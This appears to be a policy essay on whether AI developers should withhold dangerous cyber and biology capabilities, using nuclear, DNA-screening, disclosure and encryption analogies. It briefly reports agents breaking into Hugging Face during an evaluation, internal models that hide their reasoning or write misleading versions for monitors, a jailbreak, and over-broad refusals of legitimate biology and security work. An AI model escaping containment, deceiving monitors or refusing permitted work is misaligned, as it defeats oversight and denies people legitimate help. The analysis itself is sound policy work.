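The closest comparison is with American law on nuclear information, some of which is "born secret", or restricted from the moment anyone produces it. Princeton CITP's *AI “Born Secret”?* argues that a model's output could violate this law even if it only combines facts from public sources. Developers who withhold hazardous biology also worry about what a model could produce by combining public facts. But secrecy has been hard to enforce. In 1979 the government got a court order to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

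Nuclear non-proliferation has depended mainly on guarding material. According to VCDNP (2025), a disarmament research centre in Vienna, a terrorist group might be able to build a crude nuclear device from public information, so the main obstacle is getting the nuclear material. Enriched uranium and plutonium are scarce and kept under guard. Model weights, by contrast, can be copied almost for free, and a thief leaves the original in place, so nothing would be missing. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), other countries can fairly easily detect reactors and centrifuges crossing a border, but can do very little to stop the spread of a model that a developer has released openly.

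Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, since very few companies can make them. But AI Frontiers cites reports of large-scale smuggling into China and points out that better algorithms reduce the need for chips. It concludes that export controls delay the spread of AI rather than stop it. Chip controls may delay a rival that wants to train a model like Astra, but they do much less to hinder someone who only wants to run a model that is already public.

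AI Frontiers also argues that even an old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. This contrast holds better for cyber-offence than for biology, because an old model becomes less useful for cyber-offence as people fix the flaws it can find.

The main lesson of the nuclear comparison, if there is one, is to control materials as well as knowledge. That is possible in biology, where an attacker needs laboratory supplies, but a cyberattack requires no equipment scarcer than a computer.

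### Pathogen research

Biologists already have a partial control of this kind, because companies that make DNA to order can check what they are selling. Edward You, who worked for the FBI on the American guidance for these checks, describes its origins in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). The officials wanted to know what people were ordering and with what intent. The voluntary guidance, published in 2010, recommended screening both the DNA sequence and the customer. Edward You thinks the officials did much less about intent, because their expertise was in biology rather than in how people behave.

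The comparison implies that AI developers should check both the request and the person making it. They have largely done this, using classifiers for requests and trusted access for people. They have also faced You's problem, since it is much easier to recognise a hazardous subject than to tell what someone intends.

The comparison works well in other ways too. Vaccine research and weapons work can share steps, and nobody can withdraw a method once it is public. The danger can also begin inside the laboratory. A pathogen can escape before anyone publishes a paper, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

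A DNA company ships a physical product to an address and can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. An AI developer, by contrast, sends text to millions of strangers, often within seconds, and no list could cover every way of asking for something harmful.

AI development is also harder to review in advance than biology research. A biologist proposes a particular experiment, which a committee can reject. Tech Brew reports that Anthropic says Mythos Preview's hacking skills emerged without specific training. If so, a committee would have seen only a proposal to build a better general model.

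### Vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers keep a software flaw secret for a limited time while the maintainer fixes it. The comparison suggests giving a capable AI model to defenders first and to everyone else later, roughly the plan behind Project Glasswing. Another article from AI Frontiers calls for a similar disclosure system for flaws in the models themselves, because researchers who find dangerous ones have nowhere safe to report them.

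In cybersecurity, this is the closest of the four comparisons. A browser flaw found by a model is an ordinary flaw that the browser's maintainer can fix. A jailbreak of a hosted model is also much like a software flaw, since the developer can retrain a classifier and protect the model for everyone at once.

The comparison fails for the model's hacking skill itself. Nobody can issue a fix for that skill, so there is no obvious date when the secrecy should end. The best available substitute would be the point at which defenders have fixed most of what the model can find, but open-source maintainers are far from reaching it, and biology has no equivalent of maintainers to make the fixes.

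Piper's description points to another difference. Security researchers developed their rules for people who found flaws one at a time, and never had to decide how a single company should guard thousands of unfixed flaws in other people's software. Such a collection would be very valuable to a thief, even without the model.

### The encryption fight

In the early 1990s the US government classified strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. In *Lessons From the Crypto Wars*, Kehl, Wilson and Bankston recount the dispute that followed. American companies complained that foreign competitors were selling similar products, campaigners went to court, and the government dropped most of the restrictions around 2000.

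The digital-rights group EFF was one of those campaigners. *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory* (Noble and McSherry, 2026) draws on that history to oppose the Fable 5 order. Noble and McSherry argue that the encryption cases helped establish that the US Constitution protects code as speech, and that restricting access to AI models raises the same concerns. They also think rivals were already closing the gap with Mythos, so controlling one company's models deprived the public of a tool without making anyone safer.

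Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* draws nearly the opposite lesson, that the debates after the encryption lawsuits settled that the government can control the export of intangible code. The two readings are compatible, because courts allow some restrictions on speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but thinks any licensing system should include speech protections anyway.

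The comparison with encryption programs is strongest for open-weight models, which people can also copy and pass on. It is weaker for hosted models, because a company that keeps the weights can still cut off a user, which nobody could do with an encryption program on a disk. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* contrasts many advanced models with software that people can download and transfer.

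That makes control by the developer practical, but export control is still awkward. The R Street Institute points out that inspectors have no physical stock to count, users can easily disguise their location, and nothing in the Fable 5 order stopped an American from forwarding answers to a foreigner. *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* (Sherman, 2026) says that export controls have generally worked far less well on digital goods than on physical ones. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026) treats the government's quick reversal as a sign of how hard the order was to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere. That may be part of the explanation, but the government also got new safeguards and commitments from Anthropic before it lifted the controls.

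Encryption also differs from hacking in that it mostly protects the person using it, and much of the burden falls on investigators who can't read a suspect's messages. But someone can use an exploit against people who have never used the model that wrote it. EFF accepts that real cyber risks may eventually justify limited rules.

The free-speech argument is also an argument against government orders. A company that chooses not to publish its own model exercises the same freedom that EFF defends. The encryption comparison is therefore a much stronger objection to the Fable 5 order than to Project Glasswing.

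### Are the warnings marketing?

Some critics think developers exaggerate the danger to sell their models or to hold back competitors. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) calls alarming reports about new models "the best advertising money can’t buy". It points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave a frightening account of the model but left out the prompts and human help behind it. The article also stresses that companies publish these reports voluntarily, although California now requires some of this reporting.

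In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram quotes Sacks accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means getting rules that suit an established company and burden its rivals. Sacks later defended the government's action against Fable 5 on the grounds that the model was dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with dismissing Anthropic's warnings as fear-mongering.

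In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus focuses on the timing. Anthropic said Mythos was too dangerous to release, its valuation jumped, and two months later it began selling a similar model with some guardrails added. The guardrails were less trivial than he makes them sound. They blocked so much security and biology work that many of the users with the most to gain from the model complained.

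Alexander (2026) replies in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the people giving these warnings believe them. Anthropic's Dario Amodei was discussing the risk of AI destroying humanity in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics without company ties, over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 10% or more. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

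This is good evidence of sincerity, but it doesn't show that any particular claim about a model is accurate, and most of it concerns human extinction rather than hacking or biological weapons. Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a sincere warning can also be good publicity, because an AI powerful enough to wipe out civilisation also sounds capable of handling work emails.

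Anthropic gave up sales by restricting both Mythos Preview and Fable 5, and it gave defenders a lot of free use. A company that only wanted attention could have got it more cheaply. But the restrictions also brought Anthropic enormous publicity and close contact with some of the world's largest companies, which are valuable customers. Outsiders can't tell whether the company gained more than it lost.

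Anthropic's filing for its share sale doesn't settle whether warnings of danger are a sales pitch either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays the danger down quite a lot, which would be odd if danger were the sales pitch. The filing still warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But companies list risks in these filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of motive.

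If the warnings were a plan to hold off rivals, they have worked badly so far, because the government took its toughest action against Anthropic itself. The government's secret framework may still favour established companies, though.

It is more useful to ask whether the claims are true. Epoch AI concluded that the cyber abilities of the Mythos models "aren’t just 'hype'", because the advance in exploiting flaws was clear. The evidence on finding flaws was more mixed:

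- Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's break-in testing in under three weeks.
- About 30% of the flaws reported across its products were false alarms, according to Axios, though the rate fell once the company had adapted the model to its systems.
- The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a large program, though.

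Anthropic was right that the model was a real advance, but on the public evidence it may have overstated how much better the model was at finding flaws.

### Control the models or prepare society?

Some people who take the risks seriously still doubt that controlling models should come first. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capable models to remain widely available. They want a range of defences and call resilience "the most neglected component today". Resilience is society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harm even when an attacker has a capable model. It includes faster fixes and working backups in cybersecurity, and DNA screening, outbreak monitoring and quick vaccine production in biology.

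In an essay introducing their new research organisation, STABL, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics make the same mistake. Both groups, they say, treat a model's capabilities as decisive and overlook the slow human and organisational changes that determine what happens when people use it. The essay builds on their *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

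Those who put control first, such as NPSGlobal, reply that weights can't be recalled once they are public. They want to prevent release because defences may not be ready.

The disagreement depends mostly on how long control lasts and what defenders can do in the meantime. Open models lag closed ones only briefly in cyber-offence, which favours Kapoor and colleagues. But their argument that organisations change slowly also creates a difficulty for resilience. Such organisations would be slow to replace old software and install fixes, while a small criminal group can adopt a new model in an afternoon. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American infrastructure operators are already adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks.

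Few people would choose only one approach, and Project Glasswing combined the two. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". The two approaches conflict when a restriction hinders a defender, as happened when Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open model to investigate the break-in.

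### Is "dual-use" a useful term?

Calling a subject "dual-use" correctly implies that banning it would also block beneficial work. But the term covers almost everything, since chemistry lessons and ordinary programming can also help someone cause harm. AI Frontiers similarly points out that physics doctorates can help a country get nuclear weapons, yet nobody regulates them like weapons.

The word "dual" also suggests two uses of similar importance, but in most of biology and computer security, ordinary use is far more common than misuse. A developer who thinks of all virology as dual-use may treat a student and a weapons maker as equally likely to be asking. Even after Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology safeguards, one observer joked that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made", according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. Rare misuse can still justify a restriction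 if the harm would be great enough, but calling a subject dual-use is no substitute for weighing that harm against what everyone else loses.

The term "dual-use" can also make a plainly harmful request sound ambiguous. Some virology, such as research on how viruses spread, is dual-use, but that doesn't make a request for help starting an epidemic dual-use. The Next Web reports Anthropic's concern that bad actors exploit this ambiguity by presenting dangerous requests as ordinary research. A reviewer who considers only whether the subject is dual-use could approve such a request.

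Anthropic's rules for cyber requests separate high-risk from low-risk dual use and prohibit ransomware outright. SecureBio similarly distinguishes biology that anyone may ask about from biology it would open only to verified scientists. Both schemes sort particular requests instead of whole subjects, so a developer can ask what an answer would let the user do that they couldn't do already, and how bad the result could be.

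## Does the case for withholding succeed?

The case for withholding a hazardous capability rests on four premises:

- The capability gives attackers material uplift beyond the alternatives they already have.
- Withholding it costs attackers more than it costs defenders.
- The developer can keep it withheld.
- Defenders use the time this gains to build defences.

Defences matter because withholding rarely lasts. In cyber-offence, the premises support giving defenders a months-long head start, although they lose much of that time when vulnerabilities are fixed slowly. In biology, the evidence of uplift is weaker and defences take years to build, but the possible harm is much greater. This is a good reason to block a narrow set of requests, but not to keep most of biology from the public.

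Much of the vocabulary for this debate comes from philosophy. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The information may be specific data, such as the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb, or a general idea from which a capable person can work out the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points out which of many known possibilities is the most dangerous. Bostrom set out to catalogue these harms, not to weigh them against the benefits of information. Calling a model's knowledge an information hazard is therefore a reason to examine it, but doesn't settle whether to withhold it.

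### Does the model help attackers enough?

Sceptics often object that attackers can find the same help elsewhere. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a method for judging open-weight models around this objection. An analyst identifies the threat and the likely attacker, then asks what risks and defences exist without the model. The analyst then looks for evidence of marginal risk, considers how easily new defences could deal with it, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. One study had shown that open models could produce accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but people could already find such information online.

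In cybersecurity, they judged the marginal risk of automated flaw-finding to be low. They knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models for it. They also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Their assessment was reasonable in early 2024, but models have since found zero-days in hardened software and taken over a hardened simulated network. The strongest models now clearly offer uplift in cyber-offence. A particular restriction can still fail the marginal-risk test. If Anthropic's retest was right, the jailbreak behind Fable 5's suspension gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models.

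The evidence in biology is harder to interpret. According to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), controlled trials have shown that people with modest scientific backgrounds write significantly stronger plans for acquiring biological weapons when they have a frontier model. But a plan still has to be carried out, and the largest laboratory trial found no significant benefit to beginners from mid-2025 models.

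In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that existing models can already guide motivated users towards a weapon. If they are right, withholding the next model would do less to reduce the danger, because attackers could keep using current ones. To justify withholding it, a developer would need to show that the new model adds to the danger, for example by helping users design new threats.

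The public availability of hazardous information only partly answers the worry about models providing it. Bostrom points out that someone looking for a way to do harm faces a vast search. A model that picks the few relevant facts out of thousands of published papers saves that person a lot of work.

The uplift also differs greatly between attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that published research most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a discovery but could not make it themselves. A state with an excellent hacking unit may gain little from a model that matches its staff, while a moderately skilled criminal could gain a lot. By the same reasoning, people with some laboratory training would probably be a greater concern in biology than complete beginners, who may be unable to use good advice.

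*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a 2026 paper, finds that most evaluations of open models still don't systematically compare them with existing tools and closed models. It adds that a comparison on release day isn't enough, since users may later retrain the model and weaken its protections. It recommends deciding in advance which events should prompt a new comparison.

### Who loses more, attackers or defenders?

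In the argument over GPT-2, many researchers defended publication with ideas from computer security. They said that attackers would build the same thing anyway and that defenders needed to study it. Shevlane and Dafoe later replied that these ideas suit software flaws, which maintainers can often fix quickly, but that problems in other fields can be harder to fix. Scientists still have no vaccine against HIV, and the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Whether sharing knowledge favours defence depends on whether a good defence exists and how easily it spreads.

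Sharing a model that finds software flaws is different from reporting a flaw, so the reasoning above may not show that such a model should be shared or that withholding it would hurt defenders most. A report gives a maintainer one problem to fix, while a model can find thousands. If everyone got the model on the same day, attackers could start using the flaws at once while defenders worked through the backlog.

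Giving defenders the model first avoids this only for those who get it. Project Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Fixes to shared software protect many of the others, and later access schemes have reached more of them. Withholding a cyber model from the public can therefore favour defenders if trusted access is broad, but withholding it from everyone probably would not, because defenders would lose the chance to find flaws in their systems before a rival's model did.

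In biology, the case for withholding depends largely on how broadly the developer blocks. Detailed help with making a pathogen more dangerous is valuable to an attacker and to relatively few defenders. Help with ordinary virology and protein design is useful to thousands of scientists, so blocking it harms medicine far more.

In August, Anthropic wrote that AI models' growing research abilities "will undoubtedly speed the development of human therapies" (quoted in Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). It also warned that bad actors could use the same abilities for bioweapons research if developers lacked robust safety measures. If Anthropic is right about therapies, keeping its best model from most biologists delays some treatments, though nobody has measured by how much. Patients harmed by such delays are also much harder to identify than victims of an attack.

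Broad restrictions may also stop honest scientists more reliably than they stop capable attackers. The misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September involved researchers who got around its access controls. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report on AI-enabled bioweapons, told Owens that she wants large projects to produce data for curing diseases, with the most easily misused datasets reserved for legitimate scientists. That seems a much better balance than blocking whole subjects, but it only works if those scientists can get approval quickly.

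### Can the developer keep it withheld?

Open-weight models trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months in cyber-offence, so a developer can't withhold a cyber capability for long while rivals keep publishing. In biology, downloadable models probably already have the knowledge that first worried OpenAI, so developers can now withhold mainly the newer capabilities that help experts.

Some critics conclude that withholding is pointless because somebody else will release the capability anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise every developer could use the others as an excuse. That is a good way to choose a rule for the field, but a developer can't use it to work out how much its own restraint will achieve. If rivals reject the rule, restraint will only delay the capability's release.

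The rivals needn't be reckless for this to happen. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several well-meaning actors, any of whom can take a step that affects everyone. Each estimates the step's value with some error, and the most optimistic one acts, deciding for all of them. The more actors there are, the more likely it is that someone takes a harmful step by mistake.

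If *p* is the chance that one developer mistakes a harmful release for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one of *N* developers does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. If the release would do one unit of harm, and developers' errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, *p* is about 16%. The chance that someone releases the model is then about 50% with four developers and 82% with ten.

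These figures assume that developers make independent mistakes. In practice, developers read much of the same evidence, so their mistakes probably overlap and the true chances are lower. But the figures also assume that everyone acts for the common good, while a company that profits from a release has an extra reason to be optimistic about it.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest remedies such as sharing evidence, demanding a larger expected benefit before acting alone, or accepting a majority vote. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the safety concerns, and the halt lasted until the Asilomar conference the following February. The leading American and Chinese AI developers have no comparable agreement on releasing weights. National laws would only partly replace such an agreement, because the country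 with the most favourable view of a release could still allow it.

There is also a case for unilateral action, made in the forum essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that many advances came from people who defied their contemporaries, and they discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have disapproved. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that strong pressure to conform may have kept unilateral action rare enough in the past. Model weights give a further reason for caution, because a developer can still publish them after an unnecessary wait but can't take them back after a mistaken release.

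The unilateralist's curse can also lead to too much withholding. If any one of several bodies can block a release, the most pessimistic one decides. Separate vetoes for a company, a testing agency and a government department would therefore hold back some models that most of them correctly judged safe.

Withholding can help rivals. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts to suppress ideas show an adversary which ones are valuable, and that merely demonstrating something is possible can encourage others to repeat it. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview showed every competitor that a general model could reach that level of hacking skill. The company could hardly have kept quiet, since defenders needed to know why they should prepare, but the publicity may have shortened its lead.

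### What happens in the time gained?

Suppose a developer gives a new model only to defenders, who quickly use it to find 1,000 flaws. Nine months later, rivals release a matching model that lets attackers find the same flaws. Defenders fix flaws at a steady pace throughout. The table compares this with releasing the first model to everyone from the start. It measures exposure in flaw-months, where one flaw-month is one flaw left unfixed for a month while attackers have a model that can find it.

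| | 80% fixed in nine months | 20% fixed in nine months |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws still open when rivals catch up | 200 | 800 |
| Exposure if everyone gets the model at once | 5,625 | 22,500 |
| Exposure if the developer withholds it | 225 | 14,400 |
| Share of exposure avoided | 96% | 36% |

If defenders fix flaws quickly, the delay prevents almost all the exposure, and they finish a little over two months after rivals catch up. If they fix flaws slowly, they need another three years. The delay avoids more flaw-months in the slow case (8,100 against 5,400) because more flaws are open during the nine-month delay, but it only postpones most of the danger.

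One objection is that defenders would work faster if attackers already had the model, much as public disclosure pushed software companies to fix flaws in the 1990s. But even if defenders in the slow case doubled their pace as soon as attackers got the model, withholding would still avoid 36% of the exposure, because defenders would also double their pace after a release nine months later. The objection succeeds only if an early release would speed defenders up more than a later one.

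The example treats all flaws alike, although an attacker may need only one. Defenders do much better if they start with the most dangerous flaws. In practice, Mozilla fixed every flaw it reported in one version of Firefox, while few of those Anthropic reported to open-source projects have a confirmed fix. Open-source software is therefore closer to the slow case, or worse, and funding its maintainers might help more than a longer delay.

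Anthropic hopes defenders will gain a permanent advantage. That would take more than clearing one backlog of flaws, because programmers keep writing new ones. Many of Anthropic's partners now use Mythos Preview to check software before releasing it. If that becomes routine, the benefit could outlast defenders' head start.

Biologists have no similar list of flaws to fix. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense wants the United States to invest in AI-enabled disease monitoring and diagnosis, medical countermeasures, and forensic methods for tracing an attack to its source. Much of this would take years, so little of it could be done during a delay of a few months. Delay can still lower the risk without new defences, because fewer people have the capability in the meantime. But the restrictions hold back medical research for as long as they last, which is a strong reason to keep them narrow.

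### Would controls elsewhere do more?

Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2024 that information might not be a major barrier to a biological attack, and that controls at a later stage might be stronger. The leading example is DNA synthesis screening, where companies that make DNA to order check each sequence and customer. A supplier that refuses a dangerous order stops the attacker regardless of which model they used, even if it was one that anyone can download. Screening also lets honest scientists keep access to both the DNA and the model.

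FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories of an open letter calling for mandatory screening, along with leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. The AI companies give up little by supporting screening, since it costs them nothing, but the DNA companies would have to do the work.

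The White House issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains that anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the laboratory machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Suppliers must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The government's standards institute will test the screening software. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

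The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and a supplier that serves only them has little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to all suppliers, and both chambers have bipartisan bills on the subject. American law can't directly bind a foreign company that sells elsewhere, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that requiring screening from anyone who sells to American customers could spread the practice abroad. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

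*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) describes what success would look like to Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that supports screening. By 2030, more than 80% of suppliers would check both orders and customers, and 90% would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate customers would still get DNA cheaply and easily. Because an attacker would look for a supplier that doesn't check, Sentinel Bio also wants to avoid revealing which suppliers might let an order through.

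They admit that technical advances and AI agents have made many current screening methods inadequate unless they are updated, and that screening might one day become less useful than they had hoped. Sentinel Bio is therefore starting work on other physical controls, including checks by automated laboratories and companies that do experiments for hire. Edward You, who helped write the original American guidance, argues in Issues in Science and Technology for involving people who understand logistics and the relationships between suppliers and customers.

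For biology, universal screening seems preferable to broad restrictions on models, because it burdens honest scientists less and still works after a model's weights become public. It can't replace withholding entirely, since an attacker may not need a supplier and screening can fail. The RAND report that Owens describes proposes nine measures that reinforce one another, covering information, materials, detection and deterrence.

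Screening orders and withholding knowledge do little to prevent accidents by well-meaning people. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, warns that AI will bring more people into advanced biology, including hobbyists and people in poorly equipped laboratories. It recommends requiring proof of good safety practices before granting access to the riskiest models. A developer could add this to its vetting fairly easily, and it would give university laboratories and small companies a clearer standard to meet.

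Cyber-offence has no supplier that could refuse an order. The nearest equivalent is better security at the target, with faster fixes, several layers of protection, and staff who notice a break-in. These measures help against attackers using any model, so they are a necessary addition to withholding, but the organisations that most need them often can't afford them.

### Models kept inside the company

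All four premises concern outsiders, and none covers what a developer does with a model it has withheld. Mills (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people who described the debate to her said the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought this could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff were also arguing about whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use.

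Mills doesn't name her sources, and worried employees may be more likely to talk to a reporter. But in the replies she quotes, neither company disputed the account. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

Anthropic is right about internal models, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Mills's sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for human monitors. Withholding such a model protects the public from misuse by customers, but not from theft of the model or from unauthorised actions by the model itself.

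Companies also use their unreleased models internally. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Some people want companies to keep frontier models internal and sell products based on the models' work. Anthropic already does something similar when it scans customers' code with Mythos 5 without letting them instruct the model. This arrangement limits misuse by customers well, but it gives the company even more reason to keep building stronger models for itself.

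Bostrom described a related problem in military research. A country far ahead of its enemies may leak secrets faster as its lead grows. Racing further ahead would bring it little extra security and speed up everyone's progress towards more destructive weapons. The country might do better to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. An AI developer that withholds its models while training much stronger ones could face the same problem, because a larger lead makes its weights more tempting to steal. Slower development and tighter security would address this danger more directly than withholding models from the public.

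### Scrutiny and power

Withholding also makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims. Kapoor and colleagues add that a hosted model's safety filters can make some research impossible, and that scientists can't repeat an experiment once the developer retires the model. Shevlane and Dafoe, who are more sympathetic to secrecy, still value open research because it shows the public what laboratories are working on.

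Independent testing can recover part of this at much less risk. AISI, for example, did not need published weights to test GPT-6.2 Astra. But testers depend on developers for access to unreleased models. A company that never plans to release a model may see less reason to submit it for testing, so outsiders could know least about the most capable models.

Of the harms of withholding, the concentration of power grows most with time. Kapoor and colleagues object that the developer of a closed model decides alone what counts as acceptable use. In cyber-offence, the developer also decides who can use it to look for flaws in other people's software. That is tolerable for a head start of a few months, especially if the developer publishes its criteria for access. If a company kept its strongest models to itself indefinitely, it could pull further ahead in research and business while its competitors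 and critics could not examine them. A particular model might still be dangerous enough to justify keeping it private, but then somebody outside the company should be able to inspect the model and how the company uses it.
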